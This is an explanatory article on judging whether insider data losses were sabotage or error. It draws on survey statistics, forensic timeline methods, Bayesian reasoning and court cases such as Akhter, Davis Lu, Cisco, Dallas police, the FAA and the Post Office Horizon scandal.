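Two annual reports, which measure different things, supply most of the current figures, including the shares below. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) draws on interviews with 8,750 IT and security staff. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) from Verizon, a telecommunications company, draws on breach records from its own investigators and other organizations. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) puts the latest collection at more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries.

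| | Ponemon Institute | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 354, all with at least one serious insider event | Any with a breach in the collected records |
| Who pays | DTEX, which sells insider-risk software | Verizon, which sells security services |
| What counts | Damage to core data, networks or systems | Confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorized party |
| Carelessness or error | 53% of insider incidents | 8% of all breaches |
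| Malice or misuse | 27% of insider incidents | 3% of all breaches |
| Deception or stolen passwords | 20% of insider incidents | 17% of all breaches (social engineering only) |

Verizon's percentages are much smaller mainly because outsiders cause most breaches. The reports are closer if we compare only errors with misuse. Errors are about twice as common as malice in the Ponemon survey and nearly three times as common as misuse in Verizon's data. The reports agree less closely than they appear to, because Verizon's misuse group includes unapproved use of access as well as malicious use.

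The Ponemon survey's largest group also combines people whom MITRE would put in separate categories. The survey report calls them careless or negligent, for example because they ignored company policy or forgot to install updates. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) calls the same group "negligent or mistaken." Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* says it includes both people who ignored IT warnings and people who pressed the wrong button. We therefore can't tell from the 53% figure how many employees knowingly disregarded a rule.

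Stolen passwords cause a similar confusion. DTEX places them under "outsmarted" employees. TechTarget adds that category's 20% to the 53% and concludes that nearly three-quarters of insider events were nonmalicious, although the thieves who used the employees' accounts meant harm even if the employees didn't.

Both reports depend on how someone had already classified each case. If a saboteur convinces security staff that a deliberate deletion was an accident, the staff will report it to Ponemon's interviewers as negligence. DTEX benefits from high estimates of the cost of insider incidents, but it has no obvious interest in whether they are attributed to malice or carelessness.

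In the survey, a negligent incident cost an average of $747,107 and a malicious one $742,125, so the size of a loss is poor evidence of malice.

Between Ponemon Institute's *2020 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report* and its 2026 survey, the negligent share fell from 62% to 53%, while the malicious share rose from 23% to 27%. The 2020 survey covered 204 organizations and the 2026 survey covered 354, so a different mix of companies could explain some of the change.

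Errors fell from 25% of breaches in Verizon's 2024 report to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. But the total number of breaches nearly doubled between the last two reports, from 12,195 to more than 22,000, so the number involving errors rose from roughly 1,460 to 1,760. The share still fell because other kinds of breach grew faster.

Neither report gives a base rate for the deletion at 23:40. Verizon counts only breaches in which data reached someone unauthorized, a definition that ASIS International quotes from the 2025 edition, so deleting a directory without exposing its data doesn't count. The Ponemon survey covers damaged data, but its published shares combine deletions with leaks, fraud and theft. An investigator could start by assuming that carelessness is about twice as likely as malice, but would have little reason to keep that estimate after seeing in the logs what happened next.

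## How investigators read logs and timelines

Investigators usually learn more about intent from what an account did before and after a loss than from the loss itself. They study those actions by building a timeline, which puts events from several records in order using the same clock.

A recent prosecution depended heavily on what happened within a few minutes. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers, worked for a company in Washington, D.C., that supplied software to more than 45 US government agencies and stored data for some of them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the company discovered that Sohaib had a felony conviction and fired both brothers in an online meeting on February 18, 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that the following events came next.

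| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 pm | The company fires the brothers and disables Sohaib's account |
| 4:55 pm | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb finds that he is still connected |
| 4:56 pm | Muneeb blocks other users from a government database, then deletes it |
| 4:58 pm | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 pm | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs |
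| 5:14 pm | Sohaib predicts a raid, and Muneeb says he will clean up |
| 5:44 pm | Muneeb asks the AI tool how to clear the Windows event logs |
| 5:52 pm | The deletions end, after about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 pm | He copies about 1,805 government files to a USB drive |
| February 21 | A co-conspirator reinstalls the operating system on both brothers' company laptops |

Muneeb pleaded guilty on April 15, 2026, to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. On May 7 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, and the court scheduled his sentencing for September 9. The department's page, updated in July, lists a December 16 sentencing hearing but doesn't specify which brother it is for. The plea and the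 verdict support the general account, but they don't confirm every entry in the indictment.

### Building the timeline

An investigator first copies the records, beginning with those a suspect can still reach, and then works on the copies. The Akhters' company laptops were still within reach three days after the firing, which gave someone time to wipe both. Remote-access logs and other records on systems the suspect can't change often survive when the data on a laptop doesn't. The investigator should also list which records are missing and find out why. A log that overwrites itself every week can leave the same gap as one that someone cleared, but only deliberate clearing is evidence of concealment.

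The investigator next aligns the timestamps, because each machine uses its own clock, which may be wrong or set to another time zone. The investigator finds an event that two systems both recorded, such as a single login, and shifts one system's timestamps by the difference. If the database server's clock in the Akhter case had been ten minutes slow, the first deletion would have appeared at 4:46, four minutes before the company fired anyone, and retaliation would have looked impossible.

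A time-zone error could also clear a guilty person. Suppose the administrator who deleted the shared directory at 23:40 local time works one hour ahead of UTC, and the help desk's system records a request for the deletion at 22:50 UTC. If an investigator mistakes 22:50 for local time, the request seems to come 50 minutes before the deletion and looks like permission. It actually arrived at 23:50 local time, ten minutes after the deletion, and may be a cover story.

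The investigator then has to connect the account to a person, using badge records, the connection's IP address and the device used. Even if that identification is correct, it may miss someone else who was involved. Sohaib's account no longer worked, so his login couldn't appear beside the deletions. The indictment connects him to them partly through what the brothers said to each other during the deletions.

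After putting the events in order, the investigator compares the harmful act with the account's ordinary work. For the 23:40 deletion, that means collecting several months of the administrator's other deletions and noting the hour, the tool used and whether there was a ticket. The investigator should also check his colleagues' deletions, because a habit that looks suspicious in one person may be normal for the team. In Michael Thomas's trial, where nobody offered ClickMotive's employee handbook in evidence, this kind of comparison largely took the place of a written rule. On appeal, the Fifth Circuit drew on an earlier case that looked to the "expected norms of intended use", and found that what Thomas did that weekend was nothing like the tasks he performed as part of his duties.

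Before looking further, the investigator should write down what each explanation predicts. Otherwise it is easy to decide on sabotage and then read all the evidence as fitting it. A list for the invented deletion might look like the one below. Its predictions come from reasoning, and nobody has measured how often they hold.

| Explanation | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A recent grievance, a test, a secret copy | Valuable targets, including the backup | Silence, a false story or a sudden departure |
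| Negligence | The same shortcut on other nights | One ordinary task without the required check | Admits the deletion, plays down the missing check |
| Honest mistake | Work on a similar target | A wrong path, window or server | Stops, reports it and tries to restore the files |
| Deception by an outsider | A call or message from the supposed boss | Exactly what the caller asked for | Mentions the request and is surprised by the complaints |
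| Compromised account | Failed logins or an unfamiliar device | Searching through systems the owner knows well | The owner knows nothing about it |

The late hour fits every explanation in the table, so it does almost nothing to distinguish between them. A phone record showing a call from an unknown number at 23:30 fits deception much better than the other explanations, but an investigator who had considered only sabotage might never have asked for that record.

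### Before the loss

Preparation can mean testing a command, secretly copying data, removing a backup or writing code that runs only when a condition is met. Davis Lu wrote such code while he was a software developer at Eaton. In 2018 a reorganization reduced his responsibilities and his access to the company's systems.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* describes code that Davis Lu had introduced by August 4, 2019. Part of it kept starting new threads (separate strands of work inside a program) without properly ending them, until servers crashed or froze. Another part, which Lu named "IsDLEnabledinAD" for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", checked whether his account was still active in the company's directory and would lock out all users if it wasn't. This second part activated on September 9, 2019, and affected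 thousands of users worldwide.

The crashes alone wouldn't have proved much, because forgetting to end threads is a common programming error. Even the timing of the lockout could have an innocent explanation. Developers sometimes run shared jobs under their own accounts, and those jobs stop when the company disables the account, so carelessness could cause an outage the minute an employee loses access. Lu's code rules this out because it checked one person's account and then locked out everyone, which no maintenance task needs to do.

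Lu had also written the program more than a month before it went off, so he can't have written it in an outburst on the day he lost his access. Two other programs were named "Hakai", Japanese for destruction, and "HunShui", which the department translates from Chinese as sleep or lethargy. The names are weaker evidence, since programmers often give ordinary tools menacing or silly names. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

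The government's announcements differ on what triggered the switch. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* says it activated when the company terminated Lu. The other release, issued a day earlier, says the company had placed him on leave and asked for his laptop. Both say he worked there until October 2019, which fits leave better. An investigator who searched only around the formal end of his employment could have looked in the wrong month.

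An investigator who compares the timing of a loss with that of a dismissal needs to know when the employee learned of the dismissal. If managers decide on Friday to fire an administrator and tell him on Monday, a deletion on Saturday isn't a reaction to the firing unless someone warned him.

Sabotage doesn't require preparation. The Akhters seem to have had little or no plan for the deletions. According to the indictment, they asked an AI tool for database commands they didn't know. But the first deletion of a government database came only about six minutes after the firing, through a connection that should no longer have been open. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that were a mistake.

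### During the loss

The size of a loss is weak evidence of intent. Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases in 56 minutes, or roughly one every 35 seconds, and a faulty script could have deleted them faster. His command to block other users is more informative, but administrators also disconnect users before removing a database that nobody needs anymore. The command is good evidence that he meant to delete that database, and the firing a few minutes earlier is better evidence of his motive.

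Investigators can often learn more from what the damaged things have in common. Accidental damage tends to come from one mistake, such as a wrong file path, a bad script or the wrong server. Over one weekend, Thomas damaged systems that no single mistake would have reached. He deleted the backup history, issued a command to destroy a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that made backups, and left its replacement switched off. He deleted internal web pages that his colleagues used to solve computer problems. He also removed employees from the mailing lists that customers used to ask for help, so the customers' requests went unnoticed.

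Most of these acts, along with the false contact details in the alert system, made it harder for the company to notice or repair faults. Together they are much stronger evidence of intent than more deletions in one place would have been. Thomas also forwarded executives' emails to an outside account he had created that weekend, which neither maintenance nor a mistake would explain.

Skill also matters. ClickMotive employees testified that someone in Thomas's position would know that his change to the remote-access system would stop it from working after a reboot. A trainee who made the same change could more easily have claimed ignorance.

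Ignored warnings can help distinguish a mistake from other explanations, depending on what the person had to do to get past them. Many people press "yes" out of habit, so a simple confirmation proves little. If the software had displayed the directory's name and asked the administrator to type it, he would have found it much harder to claim he had the wrong window open. But he might still have been negligent, because a person in a hurry can understand a warning and dismiss it.

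The deletion of the backup at 23:40 needs the same care. If the backup was on another system with its own login, both deletions could be slips only if the administrator chose the wrong target twice. But a single wrong belief could explain both. If he thought the whole directory was obsolete, he might have deleted the backup for the same reason, and the investigator should look for whatever gave him that idea.

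### After the loss

People who damage something by mistake usually stop when they realize it. The GitLab engineer noticed after a second or two and stopped. According to the indictment, Muneeb Akhter asked "how do i clear system logs from SQL servers after deleting databases" three minutes after his first deletion, then kept deleting for another 53 minutes. Panic could explain the question on its own, but not the deletions that followed.

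Reporting the damage promptly and trying to repair it both suggest that it was a mistake. They are weaker evidence when the company would have discovered the loss anyway, and an administrator who wants to keep his job has to help with the repair whatever he intended. Investigators can learn more from whether his help was useful. A saboteur has little reason to volunteer the exact command he ran, since doing so would save the company time and expose him to blame.

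Deletions are harder to interpret. On the day his employer told him to hand in his laptop, Lu deleted encrypted data and ran a command that made it unrecoverable. An innocent employee might also permanently erase private files before returning a laptop. Lu's search history was less ambiguous. He had researched how to gain higher privileges, hide running programs and delete files rapidly. The Justice Department treated these searches as evidence that he meant to obstruct colleagues trying to fix the disruption. A developer could need any one of these techniques for work, but the combination is harder to explain. Such searches are also more relevant if they date from the week before a crash than from two years earlier.

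Thomas left for Brazil two days before a grand jury met to consider his case, and surrendered at a Texas airport nearly three years later. The court counted his flight as evidence of guilt, reasoning that someone with permission wouldn't be expected to run. But a careless person may also be terrified of prosecution, so flight is much stronger evidence that a person expected trouble than of what he intended when he acted.

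### Why preparation counts for more than concealment

Concealment arranged before the damage is stronger evidence against a suspect than concealment afterwards. People may hide an honest mistake as readily as a crime, but someone who prepares for a loss must have foreseen it. Thomas's false contact details were in place before the damage, so they count against him more than anything he did afterwards to avoid blame.

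A calculation shows how much concealment can change a judgment. Suppose an investigator has narrowed the cause of the 23:40 deletion to sabotage or carelessness and, before considering concealment, puts the odds of sabotage at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. This assumed figure is far higher than the share of saboteurs in a whole workforce because the investigator is looking only at people who have already caused a loss.

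In the Secret Service and CERT study, 76% of saboteurs tried to conceal their identity or actions. There is no matching figure for careless people, so this example assumes 5%. It also assumes that 100 of every 1,000 losses are sabotage and the other 900 are carelessness. Then 76 saboteurs and 45 careless people would have concealed something, so 63% of those who concealed something would be saboteurs.

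The same result comes from multiplying the starting odds by the ratio of the two percentages:

1/9 × 76/5 ≈ 1.7

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Carelessness was roughly twice as common as malice in the Ponemon survey, so starting odds of 1 to 2, malice to carelessness, are also worth trying.

| Careless people who conceal (assumed) | Chance of sabotage, starting from 1 to 9 | Chance of sabotage, starting from 1 to 2 |
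|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 88% |
| 20% | 30% | 66% |
| 40% | 17% | 49% |

In a company that punishes every error, 40% may be more accurate than 5%, which would make an erased command history much weaker evidence of malice.

The 76% figure is also too high for some cases because it includes the 31% of saboteurs who hid only their identity, for example by using another person's account. If the administrator deleted the directory under his own name, the relevant figure is the 45% of saboteurs who tried to hide what they had done. With 45% for saboteurs and 5% for careless people, the odds are 1 to 1.

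Multiplying the odds again for each new sign overstates the evidence of sabotage when the signs share a cause. Suppose the administrator cleared a log and then lied about it, and that each act, taken alone, is found in 76% of saboteurs and 5% of careless people. Multiplying for both acts gives odds of about 26 to 1, or a 96% chance of sabotage. But both acts probably come from one decision to hide what happened, and most people who clear a log will also lie when asked about it, so the lie adds little evidence.

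The investigator needs to know how common the lie is among people who have already cleared the log. If 90% of the saboteurs in that group lie and 80% of the careless people do, the lie multiplies the odds of sabotage by only 1.125, raising them from about 1.7 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1, or from 63% to 66%. The investigator also can't reuse evidence that went into the starting odds. If those odds were 1 to 9 partly because the administrator had just received a bad review, the investigator can't count the review again.

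The study found technical preparations in only 27% of cases, so they are less common among saboteurs than concealment is, but they should be very rare among careless people. If one careless person in 500 had done something that looked equally like a rehearsal, finding it would raise the chance of sabotage from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 94% (15 to 1). Not finding it would lower the chance only to about 7.5%, because most saboteurs leave no such trace.

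This calculation assumes that the investigator counts only convincing preparation. The study also counted ambiguous steps, such as moving critical files to one place. If ordinary administrators often do this too, one in 500 is far too low. All of these calculations also assume that the records are right. The result is best used to decide what to look for next, and 63% is a good reason to search for a test or a secret copy before accusing anyone.

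### Copying that no log recorded

A copy of the directory kept by the administrator would matter a great deal. A careful person might well make one before clearing old files, but he would mention it as soon as the department asked for the files back. If he kept a copy and didn't disclose it, the deletion is much harder to explain as a mistake. But a copy can be hard to detect, because copying files often leaves no log entry.

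In *Detecting Data Theft Using Stochastic Forensics*, Grier (2011) proposed using the times when folders were last opened to detect whether someone had copied their contents. The method is called "stochastic" because it looks for an improbable pattern across many timestamps rather than relying on any one of them.

Copying a large folder leaves a pattern in the last-opened times of the folders inside it, which Grier calls a cutoff cluster. The copying opens all of these folders in one continuous run, so immediately afterwards none has a last-opened time earlier than the copying. Later work moves some of the times forward, but normal activity never moves them back. People open some folders often and leave others alone for months, so weeks later many folders still have the time of the copying, and none has an earlier one.

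To measure it, the examiner picks a possible time of copying and sets aside folders created since. If any remaining folder was last opened earlier, the score is zero. Otherwise it is

folders last opened at that time ÷ folders last opened then or later

"At that time" means within a window somewhat longer than the copying would take. Grier suggests starting with 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. On the Windows XP system in the experiments, copying updated the times of folders but not of the files in them. The finding is therefore stronger when many files have old times but all the folders have newer ones, because it is then less likely that ordinary work had opened every folder.

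Grier tested the idea on two simulated folders with 1,000 items each and about 100 openings a day, and copied one of them on day 200. By day 300, simulated users had opened more than half the items in both folders within the previous two weeks, but the cluster from day 200 was still clear. In a real investigation, the method supported a suspicion that someone had secretly copied a folder containing about 6,000 subfolders. The score was above 0.3 for a point about 50 days earlier, so more than 1,500 subfolders had last been opened around then.

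But the same search also flagged a folder that nobody suspected, with a score above 0.9, and investigators later found that the copying had been authorized. The innocent copy therefore left a much stronger pattern than the suspicious one. The score measures how well the traces of a copy have survived, and they survive better in a folder that few people use, whoever made the copy.

Virus scans, searches and commands that list everything in a folder can leave a pattern similar to copying. Grier proposed telling them apart by which files they open or skip, in what order and how fast, but had not yet done so. If an employee works at the command line every day and such clusters appear regularly in the folders they use, a routine listing is the likely explanation. A cluster late at night might lead an investigator to check when people left the building. Grier's example continues with an employee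 who stayed late for no apparent reason after reacting angrily to a performance review. That would justify examining the employee's computer but wouldn't prove theft.

Grier considered the absence of a cluster strong evidence that nobody had copied the folder. This inference holds only if the system was recording access times, and even in 2011 some versions of Windows came with this recording turned off to save work. According to doc.surf's *Stochastic forensics*, many operating systems don't track these times by default, so the method can't be applied to them directly. A copy that skipped a single hidden or restricted folder could also produce a score of zero unless the examiner removed that folder first.

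Grier had not run blinded trials on real file systems either, so the method had no measured error rate. The missing directory presents a more basic obstacle, because deleting it may have destroyed the timestamps along with the files. The examiner would have to recover the folder records before looking for a pattern.

### Recklessness and the criminal law

Sudhish Ramesh resigned from Cisco in about April 2018. On September 24, he accessed its cloud systems, hosted on Amazon's servers, without permission. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network*, he ran code from his own Google cloud account that deleted 456 virtual machines behind WebEx Teams, Cisco's service for video meetings and messages. More than 16,000 accounts stopped working for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in employee time repairing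 the damage and refunded customers more than $1 million.

Ramesh admitted to recklessness, meaning that he knew there was a substantial risk of harming Cisco and ran the code anyway. A former employee's forbidden login and hundreds of deleted machines look like sabotage, and his plea doesn't rule that out. It records what both sides could agree on, and the charge didn't require prosecutors to prove that he wanted to hurt Cisco. The offense carries up to five years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Pleads Guilty To Damaging Cisco’s Network* (2020), and the judge sentenced him to two years and a $15,000 fine. Lu's deliberate attack cost his employer hundreds of thousands of dollars, much less than Ramesh's admitted recklessness cost Cisco.

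The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (U.S. Code, 2014) creates three damage offenses, which differ by the person's state of mind: intentionally causing damage without authorization; entering a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage; and entering without authorization and causing damage and loss, whatever the person thought would happen to the data. Recklessness and accidents therefore count only if the person had no right to be in the system, and Ramesh admitted he had none. An administrator with authorized access who carelessly destroys data usually falls outside all three. The Fifth Circuit quoted a 1996 Senate report saying that authorized insiders "face criminal liability only if they intend to cause damage".

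Thomas still had full access when he did the damage, so the government had to rely on the offense of intentional damage. On appeal, he disputed only whether he lacked permission to do the damage. The judges thought his acts alone were enough to show that he lacked it, but they also asked why someone with permission would have disabled the alerts and resigned as soon as he finished. The trial court had sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in custody, three years of supervised release and $131,391 in restitution.

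The boundary is less clear for an administrator who deliberately deletes something without wishing anyone harm. The court in Thomas's case accepted a broad reading of damage, under which an administrator who knowingly deletes a live directory intends damage even if he only wants to free disk space. The case then depends on whether he had permission. Some other courts require a negative effect on the system before they find damage.

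An administrator who types the command in the wrong window has a much simpler defense, because he never meant to delete that directory. An administrator who runs an untested cleanup script, knowing it might reach live files but hoping it won't, would usually have the same defense. His employer could fire him for recklessness, but to convict him of intentional damage, prosecutors would have to show that he meant the script to destroy those files.

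## When error was taken for crime, and crime for error

In March 2021 a technician for the city of Dallas ran a clean-up that destroyed millions of police files. Over the next eleven months the police, the city's managers and an outside law firm each considered whether he had done so deliberately, and they seem to have reached the right answer. Other organizations have misjudged intent. Siemens spent about two years treating planted faults as ordinary bugs, and the UK's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people over shortfalls that its accounting system could have created.

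### Dallas: deleting files that had never moved

Dallas was moving its servers from cloud storage back to City Hall to save money. Its archiving software had moved older files into cheaper storage, leaving placeholders that looked like the files and retrieved them when opened. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Report to the City of Dallas March 2021 Data Loss Incident* (2022), anyone moving an archived file has to restore its full contents first. For many files, a technician copied only the placeholders. He then deleted what he took to be leftover settings for the old archive, and the software deleted the archived files too.

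The law firm put the loss at 23.94 terabytes, of which the city recovered 3.26. Most of the rest was data that police had extracted from mobile phones. The City of Dallas's *Report on Data Loss* (2021) gives a similar total and a count of 8.26 million files. The practical harm was smaller than these figures suggest, because police found other copies of almost every file they had identified as potentially lost.

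Some of the evidence looked bad for the technician. In two days he deleted five storage policies and the entries for 17 computers from the archiving software. Two of his managers later concluded that the approved plan hadn't called for these deletions. To delete a policy, he had to type the phrase "erase and reuse media." The software also warned him twice that deleting the entries would delete data.

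He told the law firm that he knew the command could delete archived files but ignored the warnings because he thought they concerned old copies of data he had already moved. Having to type a phrase to confirm a command can prevent a slip, but it does little to stop someone who is wrong about what the data is. He had also waited 30 days for users to report problems, and none had. This was a poor test because a placeholder could probably still fetch its file until the old archive was gone.

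His reaction fits an honest mistake. On April 5, police staff began reporting that they couldn't open files. By 11:00 am he had stopped the deletions, at 12:08 pm he asked the software company for help, and at 12:30 pm he told his supervisor that he had made a mistake.

His later deletions are harder to explain. On April 6 an engineer at the software company advised him not to delete any more entries, yet the log records 61 further deletions between May 7 and August 5. At a council hearing reported in Fox 4's *Dallas police data loss*, a councilwoman asked why he had continued all summer. Erin Nealy Cox, who led the law firm's investigation, replied that "he did not believe these additional deletions were going to impact data."

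The dates give that answer some support. In May he had asked the software company to demonstrate the correct procedure, and all but three of the 61 deletions came after the demonstration, in about mid-June. None of the deletions destroyed data, because the data either had a copy elsewhere or had never been in the archive. Someone trying to destroy evidence would have little reason to pick those targets. The law firm still thought the deletions went against the software company's guidance and showed that he hadn't grasped how serious the first loss was.

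### How a pattern of deletions shrank

On August 13 the city manager told the council that there had been no malice and that, to the best of the city's knowledge, nothing like this had happened before, according to CBS News' *Dallas City Manager Broadnax' Office Takes 'Full Responsibility'* (2021). The city was still auditing its files, and within weeks the auditors found another 15 terabytes missing. WBAP's *A careless Dallas IT worker is looking for a new job* (2021) reported that the technician had apparently done the same thing at least twice before. The city's chief financial officer wrote that a "pattern of error" justified firing him, according to Government Technology's *Dallas Terminates Worker Who Deleted 22.5 TB of Police Data*.

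Most of the pattern then disappeared. About two of the 15 terabytes were files from the city secretary's office, and copies turned up elsewhere. The other 13 were the phone data, which the city lost because the technician had deleted one storage policy in January, during the same migration. Kirkland & Ellis found no other notable data losses. The technician had made related errors on separate occasions within a few months, and a poor understanding of the software could explain them all.

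The loss also fell most heavily on the family violence unit, because it was the only unit whose officers consistently saved their evidence to the shared drive. Officers elsewhere often kept copies on laptops and memory sticks because the drive was slow. Without that explanation, the pattern might have suggested that somebody was protecting a defendant.

From April 26 to June 9, 2021, the police department's public integrity unit investigated him for possible tampering with government records and decided that his conduct wasn't criminal. The Dallas Morning News, in *Millions of Dallas Police Files Lost over Poor Management* (2021), described that result more cautiously, reporting that the police had seen no apparent criminal intent but could neither prove nor disprove that he had erased the files on purpose. By then the FBI was helping the police find out.

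Kirkland & Ellis had better evidence because it interviewed 28 witnesses, including the technician, and examined files from his computer. It found no sign of malice, but determining motive wasn't a core purpose of its investigation, and it left the final judgment to law enforcement.

Cox told the council that the technician had been reckless but "sincerely believed he wasn't doing anything wrong." Those descriptions conflict if "reckless" is meant in the sense that Sudhish Ramesh admitted to at Cisco, which requires knowing about the risk. The technician was reckless in that sense if he realized that the warnings might apply to the only copies and went ahead anyway, but mistaken if he sincerely believed the files were safe. His training supports the view that he was mistaken. He had taken a five-day introductory course in 2018, and two of the three courses his managers sent him on in 2021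 repeated it.

### A deletion that grounded flights

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reached a similar conclusion much faster. Late on January 10, 2023, its system for sending safety notices to pilots became unreliable. Technicians switched to a backup database and worked through the night, but the problem persisted, and at about 7:15 the next morning the agency halted all departures in the United States. The outage disrupted more than 11,000 flights, according to Reuters' *U.S. FAA revokes access to system for contractors involved in computer outage* (2023). The halt was the first nationwide one since the September 11, 2001, attacks, so investigators had good reason to consider whether the outage was an attack.

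By 6:30 that evening the FAA (2023) had traced the outage to a damaged database file and announced that there was no evidence of a cyberattack. Eight days later it said contractors had unintentionally deleted files while correcting synchronization between the live database and a backup, and that it had so far found no malicious intent.

The agency didn't publish the logs or interviews behind this finding, but two facts it released make an accident plausible. First, the contractors were working on those databases as part of their job, which explains why they were there. Second, Nolen (2023), in *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration*, told senators that the agency had since added a delay to keep bad data in one database from affecting its backup. This suggests that the databases had copied the damage automatically, as the backup of the directory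 deleted at 23:40 might have done, so the trouble with the backup may not need a separate explanation.

A saboteur could also use a routine repair as cover, and finding no evidence of malice in eight days doesn't prove an accident. The FAA called its findings preliminary and kept investigating. Meanwhile, it barred the contractor staff directly involved from its buildings and systems. That was a sensible precaution whatever they had intended, but someone who later saw only the revoked access might think they had been found guilty.

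Official times can differ even in a heavily documented incident. At 8:50 am the FAA posted that it had lifted the halt, but Nolen testified that he lifted it at 9:07.

### Siemens: the faults that paid for repairs

David Tinley, a contract programmer, built spreadsheets that a Siemens office in Monroeville, Pennsylvania, used to manage orders. From about 2014 until May 2016, he planted logic bombs in them, which made them malfunction after a set date, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Siemens Contract Employee Intentionally Damaged Computers by Planting Logic Bombs* (2019). Siemens didn't know the cause and called him in to fix each malfunction. TNW's *Siemens contractor pleads guilty to planting 'logic bomb' in spreadsheet software* (2019) reports that he did this by postponing the date.

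Bugs in custom spreadsheets are common, so occasional failures wouldn't have seemed strange. Siemens also relied on Tinley to explain the failures, and he controlled the password that unlocked the spreadsheets. In May 2016, a spreadsheet failed while he was out of town. He gave Siemens staff the password so they could fix it, and they found the hidden code, according to SecurityWeek and TNW, which cite Law360's court coverage.

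It isn't clear how obvious the pattern should have been to Siemens, because reports differ on how often the failures occurred. Signorini (2019), in *Harrison City man sentenced to federal prison, probation in 'logic bomb' case*, reports one about every three months, or roughly eight in two years. TNW's article puts the interval at a couple of years, which would have left Siemens hardly any pattern to notice.

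According to Signorini, Tinley's lawyers told the court that the code displayed messages when employees used the programs incorrectly. This is hard to reconcile with a date trigger, since people can misuse a spreadsheet on any day. The lawyers also argued that he wanted to protect his proprietary work and wasn't after money. That is more plausible, because software sellers use expiry dates to prevent unlicensed use. But they normally tell their customers about the dates, and Tinley kept his secret while Siemens paid him for repairs.

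He pleaded guilty in July 2019 to intentional damage to a protected computer. The plea establishes that he meant the programs to fail, but the government's announcements don't give his motive. A judge sentenced him to six months in prison, two years of supervised release and a $7,500 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019). He also paid $42,000 to cover the investigation of Siemens's systems, a figure that doesn't measure how much he earned from the repairs.

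### The Post Office: losses that existed only in the accounts

In Dallas, people knew files were missing because they couldn't open them. In the Post Office cases, the main evidence that money was missing came from Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system, which could be wrong.

Horizon recorded the transactions at branches run by subpostmasters and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a subpostmaster counted less, the branch had a shortfall. Suppose a branch receives £5,000 in banknotes and the software records the delivery twice. The accounts then show £5,000 too much, and it looks as if the subpostmaster has taken the difference to anyone who trusts the accounts.

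In Bates v Post Office, the High Court ruled in December 2019 that Horizon contained errors that could cause apparent discrepancies in branch accounts, according to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. The judge also found that Fujitsu's staff could add, change or delete transactions remotely without the operator's knowledge. An investigator therefore couldn't assume that the operator had made every entry in a branch's accounts. A compromised account raises the same difficulty, but in this case the other people with access were support staff, who could accidentally cause a shortfall while trying to correct one.

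The law made these faults harder to expose. Under a 1984 statute, English courts could admit a computer record only with proof that the computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Post Office complained to the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law, that prosecution would be difficult unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate. The commission recommended repeal in 1997, and by 2000 the requirement had gone, according to the Law Gazette. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) quotes the classic wording of the presumption, that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time."

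The change was reasonable in one respect, because under the old rule a sound prosecution could fail on a technicality, and a trial should not have to stop while an expert certifies every device that produced a receipt. A defendant could still challenge the computer. A member of an earlier government relied on this when he refused to review the presumption, which he described as "rebuttable if there is evidence to the contrary." In *UK government failings on computer evidence risk more miscarriages of justice*, the barrister Marshall responds to that refusal and warns that the Horizon cases may be only part of a larger problem.

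In practice, subpostmasters had to find a fault in a system that the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that the Post Office didn't have to prove that Horizon was reliable, while subpostmasters who blamed it couldn't establish that it had failed. They had to rebut the presumption of reliability without the error reports, which the other side held.

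Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. There had been 90 convictions in the preceding 11 years, most of them after the system came into use in 1996. The average rose from about eight a year to more than 50. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

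Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or at least should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the company kept treating Horizon's data as accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them.

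The Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the ministry summarizes the rule as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise, and acknowledges that Horizon exposed the rule's limitations. The consultation didn't itself change the law.

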